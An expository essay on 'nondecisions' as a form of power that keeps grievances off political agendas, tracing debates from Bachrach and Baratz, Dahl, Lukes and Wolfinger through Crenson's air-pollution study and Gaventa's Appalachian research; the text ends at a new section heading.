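# Nondecisions as exercises of power that entrench the status quo

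## What a nondecision is and where the idea came from

A nondecision blocks a grievance or demand before anyone decides it, or at the point where someone would have to decide. The term comes from American political science of the early 1960s. Peter Bachrach and Morton Baratz, who taught at Bryn Mawr College, used it to criticize colleagues who measured power by counting who won public decisions. They argued that the most powerful people in a town may seldom need to win a vote, because the questions that could hurt them never reach a vote. Lawyers later brought a related charge against courts that turn cases away, and the same issue now arises with AI systems that will not answer divisive political questions. In each setting, the charge is that declining to decide is not neutral, because it preserves the status quo and so protects the people who already benefit from it.

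### The quarrel over who runs a city

The idea grew out of a dispute about method. In *Community Power Structure* (1953), the sociologist Floyd Hunter studied Atlanta, a city of half a million that he disguised as "Regional City". He identified the powerful by reputation, asking well-placed informants to name them and then studying the people named, and he found a ruling group. Lukes (2005) reprints the main findings in *Power*, a review of the controversy. The top leaders agreed most of the time on the big questions, and ordinary residents had no voice in policy. Hunter also noticed something close to what Bachrach and Baratz would later describe. He wrote that the men who controlled the city's clubs and associations kept down public discussion of any issue the power group had not approved, and that they called this "being practical". C. Wright Mills made a similar case about the whole country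 in *The Power Elite* (1956), writing of people in commanding positions that "their failure to act, their failure to make decisions, is itself an act".

Robert Dahl, a political scientist at Yale, thought that neither man had shown what he claimed. People can have a reputation for power without having power. In a 1958 article Dahl set out three requirements for a proper test: the supposed elite must be a well-defined group, there must be a fair sample of important political decisions in which the elite and other groups wanted different things, and the elite must regularly get its way in those decisions.

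He then ran a test of this kind in New Haven, Connecticut, and published it as *Who Governs?* (1961). For each decision, he identified who had proposed the winning alternative, who had vetoed someone else's proposal, and whose proposals had failed. He treated the people with the highest share of successes as the most influential. The decisions came from urban redevelopment, public education and party nominations. Different people prevailed in each field, and no single group ran all three. Scholars called this view of power "pluralist" and Hunter and Mills's view "elitist".

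A strength of Dahl's method is that it could have produced the opposite result. If one group had won in all three fields, his table would have shown it. The method's weakness is the choice of decisions to study. According to Lukes, Dahl held that a political issue hardly exists until it has the attention of a good part of the "political stratum", the minority of residents who are active in politics. But if a matter becomes an issue only once members of this stratum take it up, a study of issues cannot detect them keeping a matter out.

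Dahl had an answer to this. He argued that the political stratum in New Haven was so varied and so easy to enter that any dissatisfied group was all but certain to find someone in it to speak for them. If he was right, few serious grievances would stay outside politics for long, and a study of decisions would miss little. The rest of the argument depends largely on whether he was right, which a tally of wins and losses could not settle.

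### The second face of power

The idea of a nondecision builds on E. E. Schattschneider's *The Semi-Sovereign People* (1960), which pointed out that every political organisation favours some kinds of conflict and suppresses others. A legislature or a party, for example, has rules about who may speak and habits about what counts as business, and quarrels that don't fit these arrangements cannot become political issues. Nearly everyone in this literature repeats Schattschneider's phrase for this: "organization is the mobilization of bias". "Bias" here refers to the effect of the organisation's arrangements, not to a chairman's prejudice. A procedure that is the same for everyone can still make one kind of complaint easy to bring and another almost impossible.

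Bachrach and Baratz (1962), in *Two Faces of Power*, turned this remark into a criticism of both camps. They accepted the pluralists' objections to Hunter and his followers, but argued that the pluralists had also chosen an approach that settled the findings in advance. In their account, power has two faces, and the sociologists saw neither while the political scientists saw only one. The first, which Dahl measured, is winning when decisions are made. The second is limiting which matters come up for decision at all. In the passage that Lukes quotes, a person A exercises power over B by taking part in decisions that affect B, and also by building up values and practices that confine public debate to questions "comparatively innocuous to A". To the extent that A succeeds in confining debate, B cannot raise any issue whose resolution might seriously harm A.

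The six-page article makes a logical argument and reports no new field study. If the second face of power exists, one group may have decided which issues came up for decision, or simply benefited from that selection, even when many different groups win the decisions. This does not show that New Haven had such a group. Stone (2006), in a commentary published under the same title in the *American Political Science Review*, describes the article as a third way, neither elitist nor pluralist, and notes that Bachrach and Baratz did not defend Hunter's reputational approach. By then the article had 543 citations, by the journal's count.

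They also denied that the second face always serves a small elite. In their 1970 book *Power and Poverty*, they defined the mobilization of bias as a set of dominant values, beliefs, rituals and procedures that consistently benefit some people at the expense of others. They thought the beneficiaries are usually a minority but can be a clear majority, and gave the example of the frustration of Americans who opposed the war in Vietnam.

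### Two definitions that do not match

The 1962 article named the phenomenon, and *Decisions and Nondecisions* (Bachrach and Baratz, 1963) defined it a year later. A nondecision-making situation exists, in their account, when certain forces effectively prevent grievances from growing into "full-fledged issues which call for decisions". The forces they list are dominant values, the accepted rules of the game, existing power relations among groups, and the instruments of force, acting alone or together. A grievance held back in this way is a latent issue, which is real to the people who hold it but has not become a public question.

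Bachrach and Baratz write that nondecision-making is "clearly distinguishable" from the negative aspects of decision-making, which they describe as "deciding not to act or deciding not to decide". They reason that the mobilization of bias is enough by itself to keep a latent issue from becoming a question for decision, without anyone having to refuse anything. In the 1963 sense, a council that debates a proposal and shelves it has engaged in decision-making with a negative result.

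Their illustration comes from "Springdale", a small town that the sociologists Arthur Vidich and Joseph Bensman had described in 1958. The school administrators there had serious grievances but kept quiet because they knew that rural values prevailed in the town, that it settled its business by unanimous vote, and that few of its leaders were professional people like themselves. Bachrach and Baratz admit that the administrators made a choice, but no one in authority had made any decision about the grievances, and the leaders may not have known that there was anything to decide.

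Even within the 1963 article, the meaning of nondecision-making shifts slightly. The opening pages describe it as the practice of confining decisions to "safe" issues by *manipulating* a community's values and institutions, which suggests that people do it on purpose. The formal definition near the end doesn't require anyone to act on purpose, and it fits Springdale much better than the opening description does.

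Critics had objected that no one can observe an event that does not happen. In *Power and Poverty*, Bachrach and Baratz replied by redefining the nondecision as an act. Lukes quotes the new wording, in which a nondecision is a decision that results in the "suppression or thwarting of a latent or manifest challenge" to the decision-maker's own values or interests. Bachrach and Baratz added that someone may stifle a demand for change before anyone voices it, keep it covert, or block it before it reaches the body that could grant it. If all that fails, officials may wreck it during implementation.

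This definition is wider than the old one because it includes *manifest* challenges, which people have made openly. Raymond Wolfinger, who had watched New Haven's mayor at work and sided with the pluralists, thought it was too wide to be useful. In *Nondecisions and the Study of Local Politics* (1971), he complained that under the new wording a decision-maker seems to commit a nondecision every time he wins. He collected examples from the book, which reports research in Baltimore. In one, the city's leading business association warmly supported racial integration. Bachrach and Baratz counted this as a nondecision because it helped to keep middle-class and militant black residents divided.

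Wolfinger is right about the wording, because the definition does not exclude an open vote that a challenger simply loses. The authors probably did not mean to count such a vote, since their list of stages leaves it out.

In another respect the 1970 definition is narrower, because it requires a decision and therefore someone who decides. Lukes is the more useful critic here. He objects that a system's bias often persists through habits and institutional routines that no individual chose. The silence in Springdale, the model case in 1963, is hard to describe as anybody's decision. Bachrach and Baratz tried to include such cases by saying that merely supporting the established political process tends to protect those on top, but this stretches the meaning of "decision" considerably.

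### Four ways for an arrangement to survive

An apartment building with thirty flats and ten parking spaces can illustrate what each definition covers. Years ago the spaces went to the owners of the largest flats, several of whom now sit on the residents' board. The other households park in the street and resent it.

Suppose that residents grumble on the stairs but nobody raises the matter. The annual meeting has always dealt with repairs and fees, and newcomers do not like to make a fuss. In a second case, one resident writes to the board asking it to reallocate the parking spaces, and the chair leaves her letter off the agenda. In a third, the board hears her request, then announces that it will take no position and that neighbours should settle parking among themselves. In a fourth, the board hears her request and votes that the present allocation is fair and will stand.

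The parking allocation stays the same in each of these cases, but the resident's options differ. If the board votes to keep it, she can name those who voted for it, and she can dispute their reasons or try to unseat them. If the board takes no position, she knows who declined to take one, but she has no ruling on parking to challenge. She may never find out what the chair did with her letter. If nobody has said anything, she has no act to complain of.

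The two definitions sort these outcomes differently:

| What happens to the complaint | A nondecision in the 1963 sense? | A nondecision in the 1970 sense? |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody raises it | Yes. The building's habits are enough to keep it latent. | Doubtful, since no one has decided anything. |
| The chair keeps it off the agenda | Probably. It never becomes a question for the board, although the chair has knowingly stopped it. | Yes, if the chair's own values or interests are at stake. |
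| The board hears it and declines to rule | No. This is "deciding not to decide". | By the general wording, if the board's own values or interests are at stake. The list of stages omits it. |
| The board votes for the present allocation | No. This is an ordinary decision. | By the general wording, on the same condition. This is Wolfinger's complaint. |

"Nondecision" is now used loosely for all of the first three rows. Two narrower terms help distinguish them. Agenda exclusion means that the matter never reaches the body that could decide it, either because nobody raises the complaint or because the chair stops it on the way. Abstention means that the board has the question in front of it and openly declines to answer. A vote for the present allocation is a decision, even though it changes nothing.

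The political scientists wrote mainly about agenda exclusion, and the legal critics mainly about abstention, because a court that turns a case away has usually been asked for a ruling. The two literatures overlapped as early as 1968, when Jan Deutsch took up the political scientists' idea in a *Stanford Law Review* article on neutrality and the Supreme Court. As Wolfinger quotes him, Deutsch held that no study of political power is complete without a close look at where a community's agenda came from and what is on it.

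Still, the legal critics cannot rely on Bachrach and Baratz alone. Bachrach and Baratz explicitly excluded abstention in their 1963 article, and their 1970 definition includes it only where the abstaining body is protecting its own values or interests. A judge ordinarily has no personal stake in the dispute she declines to hear. Similarly, if every member of the residents' board travelled by bicycle, their refusal to take a position would leave the parking unchanged, but it would be hard to call that a defence of their interests. Anyone who says that such a board has exercised power, or has failed to be neutral, needs a further argument.

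Both definitions also assume that somebody has a grievance. Lukes dropped that assumption in the first edition of his book, in 1974, and added what people now call the third face of power, which is shaping what others want so that they accept their place in the existing order and no conflict arises. In the apartment building, an example would be a household that parks in the street and thinks it natural that the big flats have the spaces. Bachrach and Baratz, by contrast, held that if an observer can find no conflict, open or hidden, the observer must presume that people agree.

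## How grievances are kept from becoming issues

Before the household that parks in the street can get a space, someone has to voice the complaint, and enough neighbours have to see it as a matter for the whole building. The complaint then has to get onto the agenda of the annual meeting and win the vote there. Finally, somebody has to repaint the numbers on the spaces. The demand can fail at any of these stages, and Bachrach and Baratz's *Power and Poverty* (1970) lists all of them except the vote.

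### Where a demand can stop

While the neighbours only grumble on the stairs, their grievance is "covert" in the book's terms. It becomes "overt" when they express it and make an issue of it. Lukes quotes the book's claim that an investigator can still observe covert grievances "in their aborted form". In the apartment building, that might mean asking residents what they complain about at home.

A complaint can fail to reach the agenda without anyone wishing to suppress it. Hayes (2014) points out in *Bias In Agenda-Setting* that problems arise faster than any political system can attend to them, so some filter is unavoidable. Hayes suspects that the filter systematically favours some people, citing American politics, where capital gains tax relief repeatedly becomes a prominent issue and homelessness does not. One such contrast is a reason to look for bias, but it can't establish that there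 is any.

One group can also keep another's grievance off the agenda without confronting that group. Jordan-Zachery (2018), in *Nondecision-Making*, calls this an indirect conflict, in which A persuades B to do one thing and so leaves C little chance of persuading B to do another. If the owners of the large flats get the board to spend the year on a new lift, the board may have no time for parking, although the owners have never discussed it with the people who park in the street.

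Failures at the last stage are easy to overlook because the challenger has officially won. White leaders in Baltimore celebrated the fairly peaceful desegregation of the city's public schools in the 1950s. According to Baltimore Heritage, a local preservation group, school officials then failed to sustain the early progress, and segregation returned. The group ties this reversal closely to segregated housing, so it may not have been planned. Under the 1970 definition, it would count as a nondecision only if officials' choices had thwarted the change.

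### Force, threats and promises

*Power and Poverty* describes four ways of stopping a demand, and the most direct is force. Police may break up a meeting, or private citizens may beat the organisers while the police do nothing. The people targeted know what happened and usually know who did it.

In 1963, Bachrach and Baratz distinguished force from power. By their definitions, A has power over B when B gives in for fear of what A might do. A resorts to force when B has not given in and A carries out the threat. Using force to block a grievance is therefore "an admission of defeat" by someone who had hoped the threat would be enough.

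Using force can also weaken later threats. When the German occupiers killed civilian hostages in the Second World War, resistance stiffened, apparently because more people came to value freedom above their lives. A mild punishment can fail because it is bearable, so a child who loses a favourite toy for a while may misbehave again. But punishing one person may frighten others into compliance, which is the usual reason for doing it.

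Threats and promises take less effort. The 1963 article calls both sanctions, and anyone who controls something the challenger values can use them, whether an employer, a landlord or a party boss. The challenger sees the threat clearly, but often nobody else does. It works only if she understands what the other person wants, regards the penalty as a loss, minds that loss more than giving up her demand, and believes the penalty will follow. Threats did not stop Black protesters from holding sit-ins in the American South, because the protesters cared more about their cause than about avoiding injury. Nor did threats stop Indians from sitting on railway tracks in defiance of the British, because the Indians knew the British would not run them over.

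A promise can have the same effect as a threat. The board might offer the most persistent complainer the next free parking space, and the other households would lose their best advocate. But rewards run out. The 1963 article gives the example of American presidents, who have fewer government jobs left to offer after trading some for votes in Congress. Threats also stop working if the person making them never carries them out.

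### Old rules and new ones

A third way is to invoke an existing norm or procedure. The chair might send the parking complaint to a committee for study, or a neighbour might call it disloyal to a building where everyone gets along. Neither of them needs to hurt anyone or offer anything. The challenger gets a response about procedure or her own character, but her complaint about parking goes unanswered.

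A referral to a committee is hard to object to, since some proposals do need study. It also takes the board very little effort, while the complainers have to keep turning up, and some may have moved away before the committee reports. The board's main risk is that the committee will examine the grievance seriously and recommend a change.

An accusation of disloyalty works only while people care enough about loyalty. Senator Joseph McCarthy's career shows this, though Bachrach and Baratz used it to illustrate the difference between influence and power. McCarthy posed as the chief defender of national security when the public put security above civil liberties, and for a while he silenced almost all opposition. This position let him threaten to campaign against senators and to ruin officials by accusing them. When the public's fears subsided, he lost his influence and then his power.

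The fourth way is to change the rules so that the demand no longer qualifies. For example, the board might adopt a by-law requiring signatures from two-thirds of the owners for any proposal to reallocate parking. Only people with authority over the rules can do this, and they have to do it openly, so residents can attack the by-law when the board proposes it. Once the by-law is in force, nobody has to refuse a proposal that lacks the signatures. A resident who arrives five years later finds a general requirement that names no one, and she may not connect it with the old quarrel. The drawback for the blockers is that the by-law binds them too if they ever want to rearrange the spaces.

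This last route is also the hardest to distinguish from routine administration. The board might have raised the threshold because trivial motions were taking up the whole meeting. A reader cannot tell from the by-law alone whether that was the reason or whether the board wanted to keep grievances off the agenda. Even the minutes may not settle the question if the board had both reasons.

### Silence when defeat looks certain

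Each of these routes requires someone to act against the challenger, but sometimes she gives up before anyone does. Jordan-Zachery describes a weaker party who makes no demand because she wants to avoid a confrontation or fears sanctions. Political scientists call this "anticipated reactions", a phrase from Carl Friedrich.

In 1963, Bachrach and Baratz used Friedrich's phrase to describe the *stronger* party. A president who sends Congress only the bills it will accept has trimmed his proposals to suit its members, but he may see every bill pass, and an observer could easily conclude that he controls Congress. The two uses of the phrase are compatible. In both, one side adjusts to what it expects from the other, which leaves no open disagreement for a researcher to record.

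The school administrators in Springdale adjusted in this way. Their silence counts as a nondecision because the only choice anyone made about their grievances was the administrators' own choice not to raise them. In the 1963 account, they kept quiet because they realised that the town's leaders "could, would, and often did" use authority, power and influence against them. The leaders could do so simply by upholding the town's customs.

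The words "often did" matter because, if the leaders had often defeated demands like these, the administrators were drawing on experience, and some earlier decisions help to explain their silence. If nobody had made such demands before, the administrators were guessing and could have been wrong. The 1963 article calls this kind of mistake the "rule of misanticipated reactions". It covers someone who gives way and later learns that she misread what the other person wanted, or that he never intended to punish her.

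There is some evidence that Springdale's leaders would yield to pressure. In Vidich and Bensman's study, Wolfinger found an account of a Community Club whose members prodded the village board to act. When supporters of a measure gathered enough backing, the board gave them what they wanted, because it feared that they would otherwise run their own candidates against its members. On this reading, it was the board that anticipated reactions. The account shows that the town's customs didn't stop every demand, and that the school administrators' silence is weak evidence of what would have happened if they had spoken. It doesn't show that the administrators were mistaken, since an employee of the town may not be free to organise against the people who run it.

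People may also keep quiet for reasons other than fear. Bachrach and Baratz suggested studying nondecisions with the categories they had proposed for decisions, which distinguish motives that look identical from outside. One household may say nothing about parking because it fears that the board will neglect its repairs, which would be a response to power. Another may dislike the allocation but accept the board's way of settling such things as reasonable, which Bachrach and Baratz would call authority. A third may follow neighbours it respects, and a fourth may conform without noticing that it had a choice. Wolfinger adds an explanation from the economist Mancur Olson, who argued that staying out of collective action can be rational because one person's effort makes so little difference to the result. A household that reasons this way may stay silent even if it expects no resistance from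 the board.

The powerful sometimes keep quiet too. Wolfinger cites a study of Seattle by the sociologist Delbert Miller, who used Hunter's reputational method to identify a "power structure" of big businessmen. The most important issue during his research was a proposed right-to-work law, which would have restricted agreements that require workers to join a union. Most of the leading figures favoured the law but were afraid to say so in public, and it failed.

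The dispute over New Haven was partly about how to interpret a lack of objections. The Citizens Action Commission, a body of prominent residents attached to the city's redevelopment programme, did not object to Mayor Richard Lee's proposals. Dahl treated this as part of the evidence that business leaders did not control redevelopment. Bachrach and Baratz suggested that the commission might have been so powerful that Lee "ventured nothing it would find worth quarreling with", which would also explain the lack of objections.

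Wolfinger also pointed out that by the early 1960s people in New Haven saw the commission as under the mayor's control. The city's renewal programme was enormous, at about $790 per resident in 1966 on a measure based on federal renewal grants, compared with an average of about $54 for all cities. A mayor who was mainly trying to avoid trouble would hardly have gone so far unless business leaders wanted large-scale redevelopment as much as he did, a possibility that Wolfinger's figures leave open.

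### The Baltimore study

In the 1960s, Bachrach and Baratz did field research in Baltimore on how the city's political leaders dealt with poverty and with the demands of its black residents. President Lyndon Johnson had launched the War on Poverty in 1964, and local activists were using its programmes to seek resources for segregated neighbourhoods. According to Baltimore Heritage, the programmes occasionally supported the activists, who also protested against them.

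According to Lukes, the study describes how the mayor and various business leaders made a series of decisions that kept Black residents' still "inchoate" demands from becoming politically threatening issues. The mayor and his allies made certain appointments, set up task forces on poverty and supported some kinds of welfare measures. The task forces are an example of referring demands to committees. The appointments and welfare measures are closer to promising rewards, since they give some people part of what they want and may leave the larger demand with fewer supporters.

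The nondecisions that Wolfinger collected from the book include appointing conservatives to municipal boards and commissions and appointing liberal majorities to the task forces. These seemingly contradictory appointments could be compatible if the boards made binding decisions and the task forces only gave advice. A mayor could then show sympathy through the task forces while keeping control of the binding decisions. To support that reading, a study would need to follow specific demands through these bodies and record what happened to them.

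In February 1965, the city created a 21-member commission for its anti-poverty programme, with ten members from the groups that its Community Action Program served. A listing in the Maryland State Archives shows one-year terms for these ten and three-year terms for most of the others. The listing doesn't give a reason for the difference. Shorter terms would make it easier to drop a member who caused trouble, but they might also have been meant to give more residents a turn.

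Wolfinger's more damaging complaints concern the evidence. The authors had surveyed a sample of Baltimore residents, but he found almost nothing from the survey in the book. An appendix on the key actors in anti-poverty politics omits unions, political machines, civil rights groups and neighbourhood organisations without explanation. The book also never describes who in Baltimore received public benefits and who bore the burdens, although its authors had criticised others for neglecting this. Wolfinger could not see how their material differed from an ordinary narrative of political controversy.

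Lukes, who was far more sympathetic to the idea, also called the study "very thin and inadequate" because it looked only at individual decisions to head off demands. Black residents had stayed out of Baltimore politics for a long time, and for much of it they had not even tried to get in. A list of the mayor's appointments is little help in explaining those years. Lukes thought a fuller study would explain the residents' absence by the inactivity of leaders and the weight of political, industrial and educational institutions.

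In the authors' account, an open struggle that included riots forced the blocked grievances onto the agenda. They date the start of open political conflict between black leaders from the inner city and the white political elite to a major race riot during their fieldwork. This sequence fits their view that the city's leaders had been containing real grievances. It doesn't show which of the leaders' measures had contained them, because unrest on that scale would have overwhelmed all the measures together.

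### When an issue breaks through

In their 1963 article, Bachrach and Baratz described in general terms what happens when a submerged issue comes into the open, using the example of the demands then emerging from black Americans in the South. They expected defenders of the existing order to use its values and procedures "directly and consciously" against the challengers, and said that doing so necessarily puts the established bias at risk.

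They don't explain why it should, but their account of authority suggests a reason. They argue that people accept a command as authoritative when they believe that someone *could* justify it to them in terms of their own values, even if no one has. In their example, a householder lets a policeman in because she assumes he has a good reason. If she discovers that he has none, she may go on cooperating, but only because of his power. People in Springdale could have accepted the custom of settling everything unanimously in the same way, without examining it. As long as the school administrators kept quiet, no one had to say why the custom should govern how a school is run. If the administrators had spoken and the leaders had cited the custom against them, the leaders would have had to defend it, and some residents might have found the defence poor.

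Still, "necessarily" is too strong. The same article observes that using force against one person can make later threats against others more credible, and an open appeal to custom could work similarly. If Springdale's leaders had voted the administrators down and most of the town had approved, the next person with a complaint about the school would have had more reason to keep quiet than the administrators did.

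## How researchers test whether a nondecision took place

If the next person in Springdale with a complaint keeps quiet, a researcher who visits a year later will find no petition, vote or quarrel, just as they would in a town where nobody had a complaint. Between 1963 and 1975, critics of Bachrach and Baratz made several arguments that no method could reliably tell the two towns apart. Those who replied gradually developed a standard of proof, which a few researchers have tried to meet.

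### Evidence of something that did not happen

Nelson Polsby, a pluralist, asked in 1963 which non-events a researcher should study. In a passage that Lukes quotes, he wrote that every event has an infinity of alternatives that did not occur, so somebody has to choose among them. Polsby would accept outcomes that a significant number of residents wanted and did not get, but not a list that outsiders had drawn up without regard to residents' wishes, because it could prejudice the findings. This restriction mostly fits the original idea, since a latent issue in the 1963 sense is a grievance that people already have. But Polsby thought Dahl's New Haven method would probably detect any goal that residents *explicitly pursued*, and the school administrators in Springdale had not pursued theirs.

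Richard Merelman's *On the Neo-Elitist Critique of Community Power* (1968) raised a more basic objection. It criticized, among other ideas, "false consensus", the idea that people may agree with their leaders only because the leaders have shaped their opinions. Merelman invoked Karl Popper's rule that a scientific theory must be open to refutation. If open conflict in a town counts as a sign of an elite at work, and calm counts as a sign that the elite has already won, then no town can count against the theory.

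Bachrach and Baratz's 1963 article already contained a partial answer to Merelman's objection. They conceded that a nondecision "is not visible to the naked eye", but held that a researcher can discern a latent issue and the mobilization of bias, and study how the bias affects the issue. On that account, a town where patient questioning uncovers no grievance is a counterexample. Merelman's objection is stronger against Lukes's third face of power, which does not require a grievance.

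Merelman also argued that past and present demonstrations of power are the best guide to the reactions people now anticipate. If so, researchers should be able to find a record of earlier fights where an elite rules through fear. He pointed out that even Springdale's close-knit leaders had faced an open challenge and had sometimes disagreed with each other.

Wolfinger was more concerned with practical difficulties. He argued in 1971 that research on nondecisions needs data that are hard or impossible to get. *Power and Poverty* had itself warned that direct questions would achieve little, because the people involved might be unaware of what had happened, anxious to hide it or preoccupied with defeat. Wolfinger did not think a theory of how people behave when left to themselves would help either. If residents fail to protest when the theory predicts they will, either someone's power stopped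 them or the theory is wrong, and he saw no way to tell which.

In *Comment* (1971), Frederick Frey, who had refereed Wolfinger's article, proposed dividing the research into two phases. The researcher first uses theory and comparison to establish grounds for expecting someone to attempt influence, and then looks for whatever prevented the attempt. The comparison addresses Wolfinger's point. If people in similar towns protest, the prediction has some support, and the lack of protest in the town being studied needs an explanation.

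In his *Rejoinder to Frey's “Comment”* (1971), Wolfinger agreed that analysts who watch only open conflict miss many exercises of power, and said he knew of no researcher who disputed this. Dahl had counted a proposal passing without opposition as a sign of its proposer's influence. But his measure required a proposal, so it could not detect grievances that nobody had turned into one.

In *Nondecisions and Power*, Debnam (1975) complained that the concept merged covert control, in which someone blocks a demand for his own benefit, with the mobilization of bias, which can work against anyone, including decision-makers. Debnam also thought that ordinary analysis of decisions could handle everything worth studying in the idea.

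In *Power and Its Two Faces Revisited*, Bachrach and Baratz (1975) replied that Debnam had contradicted himself. He said that researchers could observe nondecisions by analysing decisions, but he also called them non-events, which nobody can observe. Bachrach and Baratz were right about the inconsistency, but researchers still need to distinguish covert control from bias in a procedure. To establish covert control, a researcher needs evidence of what somebody did and why, while procedural bias might show up only in a long record of which complaints got through.

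In the same reply, Bachrach and Baratz conceded that they had probably been wrong to equate people's interests with what people themselves feel, because this left them unable to analyse a place with no dissent. Dropping that restriction would let them study such places, but it would also revive Polsby's worry about outsiders deciding what residents ought to want.

Lukes thought some critics had concluded too quickly that nobody exercised power in cases where researchers had trouble showing that someone did. In his view, any claim about power needs an account of what people would otherwise have thought or done (the counterfactual) and a mechanism by which someone prevented it. The counterfactual is easy to identify in an open conflict. When the residents' board votes down a resident's request for a parking space, everyone knows what she wanted. If she has never asked, the researcher needs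 other evidence, such as a similar building where the owners of the large flats do not run the board and residents raise parking every year.

### Gary and East Chicago

Lukes cites Matthew Crenson's *The Un-Politics of Air Pollution* (1971) as his example of how to meet both requirements. Crenson asked why many American cities had failed to make a political issue of their dirty air. The subject was well chosen because smoke harms people whether or not they complain about it, and Crenson could safely assume that they would rather not breathe it. He first showed that neither the amount of pollution nor the social make-up of the population could fully explain why some cities dealt with the problem and others did not.

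He then studied two neighbouring steel cities in Indiana with similar populations and equally polluted air. East Chicago acted to clean its air in 1949, but Gary did not until 1962. One company, U.S. Steel, had built and dominated Gary, which also had a strong party organisation. East Chicago had several steel companies and, when it passed its pollution ordinance, no strong party organisation.

In Crenson's account, U.S. Steel affected the issue at three points. For a long time nobody in Gary raised it, because people knew the company's reputation and anticipated its reaction. When activists raised it, they failed for some years. The city finally passed an ordinance, largely because state or federal authorities were threatening to act, but the company still influenced its contents. U.S. Steel hardly ever intervened directly.

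One activist in Gary recalled that U.S. Steel executives would nod, agree that air pollution was terrible and then do nothing either way. "If only there had been a fight, then something might have been accomplished!" he said. A company that openly opposes an ordinance has to give reasons, which the other side can attack. The activists could not get U.S. Steel to take a clear stand, so they had no position to argue against.

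Crenson concluded that the company's "mere reputation for power, unsupported by acts of power" was enough to hold back the issue. This conflicts with Merelman's view that fear depends on demonstrations of power. The two views might be reconciled if building a city and paying its wages count as such a demonstration, though a study of political decisions would not detect it.

### The wider sample

Two cities can suggest an explanation but are too few to test it well, so Crenson went on to compare 51. His data, including the evidence on whether industry had a reputation for power, came from interviews with political leaders. He found that air pollution tended not to become a prominent issue where industry had such a reputation, and that it was also less likely to become one where industry said nothing about dirty air.

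Strong party organisations generally held the issue back too. Clean air benefits everyone a little, while the cost falls heavily on a few firms. Party leaders who trade in specific favours gain little from a benefit they cannot direct to particular supporters. Yet where industry was thought powerful, a strong party improved the issue's chances. Crenson argued that such a party would want to trade for industry's influence, and pollution presumably gave it something to bargain with.

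Crenson also found that in cities where business and industrial development was a local concern, people tended to ignore air pollution. He took this as evidence that one issue can drive another off the agenda. If so, a researcher who studies each field separately, as Dahl did in New Haven, may miss how a prominent issue such as redevelopment affects the others.

Crenson's measure looks like a return to Hunter's reputational method. Dahl's objection to that method has less force here, since Crenson believed that reputation itself kept people quiet. But the correlation would be partly circular if the leaders he interviewed judged industry to be powerful partly because nobody had ever challenged it over smoke. The lack of an issue would then have helped produce the reputation.

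### What the comparison cannot exclude

Gary had both a dominant company and a strong party, and either might have been enough to delay action. Lukes says that when two people each do enough to change someone's conduct, both exercise power in an "operative" sense, although neither alone makes a difference to the result. This describes the situation but doesn't show whether Gary would have acted sooner without U.S. Steel. Comparing the 51 cities is more useful for that, provided that enough of them had a dominant company or a strong party but not both.

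Residents might also have stayed quiet because they wanted to keep their jobs. Lukes thinks it more than plausible that people in Gary would have chosen clean air, given the choice and fuller information, but he assumes that the choice would not have increased unemployment. Greer's (1974) study of water pollution in Gary, *Obstacles to Taming Corporate Polluters*, gives reason to doubt that assumption. Officials feared that U.S. Steel might leave if pressed to clean up its water, and Greer thought the fear had an objective basis. The cost of pollution equipment often played a significant part in companies' decisions to phase out older mills.

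A steelworker could therefore have hated the smoke and still thought it better to say nothing. East Chicago also depended on steel, which makes the comparison fairer, but a city with several companies would have had less to fear from losing one. Crenson's design cannot show whether people kept quiet because they feared the company or because they had weighed the matter and wanted to keep the mill. Some would say that the ability to close a mill is a form of power over the people who work there. If so, the nondecision resulted from the company's economic position, and the company's political reputation explains less than Crenson claimed.

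The comparison also uses East Chicago to estimate what Gary's residents would have done without the block. Gonzalez (2005), in *The Politics of Air Pollution*, argues that locally oriented economic elites drive clean air policy. If he is right about cities of this kind, East Chicago's early ordinance may reflect what part of its business elite wanted, which would make it weaker evidence about ordinary residents in either city.

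Pollution controls in two industrial places can also differ for reasons other than the influence of a company that stays silent. Szymanski (2025), in *Air Pollution Control in New Jersey and Ohio*, compares two densely populated, heavily industrialised states that both worried about keeping their economies competitive. After the Second World War, New Jersey built much stronger air pollution controls, while Ohio, an early pioneer, fell behind. Szymanski looks for the explanation in institutional legacies and the bureaucratic politics they shaped. Her study doesn't test for nondecisions, and it concerns how strong the controls became more than whether anyone raised the issue. But a researcher who wants to attribute a difference between cities to industry's reputation would have to check for similar causes.

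Debnam admired Crenson's ingenuity but objected that, in the wider sample, the method had reduced 51 cities to "statistical artifacts", with little left of the communities themselves. He was willing to treat a city's inaction as a matter of power if someone could show it was intentional. A correlation between reputation and silence can't show that, and even the detailed account of Gary is mostly about what U.S. Steel did not do. Lukes would not require intention, so he and Debnam could accept all of Crenson's findings and still disagree about whether the company had exercised power.

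### The same place at another time

A researcher can also compare a place with its own past. Lukes suggests watching how people behave in "abnormal times", when the usual controls are absent or relaxed, an idea he takes from the Italian Marxist Antonio Gramsci. Gramsci's example was the Church, which lost many followers when the French Revolution cut its links with them. Lukes adds the example of how Czechs reacted when the authorities loosened their control in 1968. He calls such evidence instructive but not conclusive. People may change their minds in a crisis, so what they do then doesn't prove what they privately wanted before. In ordinary times, he would look at how people respond when they see a chance to escape from a subordinate position.

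John Gaventa applied a comparison of this kind to Clear Fork Valley, a coal-mining valley in central Appalachia. In *Power and Powerlessness* (1980), which drew on both Bachrach and Lukes, he asked why people who lived with stark inequality so seldom challenged it. He first examined how industry had shaped a "company valley", then the rise and defeat of union protest between 1929 and 1933, and finally the quiet politics of his own time, including issues and non-issues in local elections and the reform movement inside the United Mine Workers.

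Like East Chicago in the comparison with Gary, the protest of 1929 to 1933 gives some idea of what residents of Clear Fork Valley might do under other conditions. An organised revolt is also hard to explain if the local culture had always been fatalistic, which weakens the explanation outsiders often give for Appalachian quiet. The sequence of revolt and then quiet fits Gaventa's view that people who lose repeatedly learn not to try, and that their silence can then outlast the threats that produced it.

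That view differs from the simplest account of anticipated reactions in what it predicts once a threat disappears. Residents who are quiet only because they expect punishment should speak up soon afterward, but those whom defeat has taught to expect nothing from politics may change little at first. So people who stay quiet after a block weakens may never have had a grievance, or the block may have worked unusually well. In Clear Fork Valley, the earlier revolt is evidence that residents did have a grievance, but it can't rule out changes in the valley's population or economy during the decades between the revolt and Gaventa's fieldwork.

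Gaventa has since warned against exaggerating how quiet the region is. In *Power and Powerlessness in an Appalachian Valley* (2019), he returned to the study after commentators had used cultural stereotypes to explain the region's support for Donald Trump. He argued that they had overlooked widespread rural resistance, past and present, and pointed to local grassroots activism. A researcher who relies on election results and council minutes could miss such activity and conclude that nobody objects.

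### Issues that were once on the agenda

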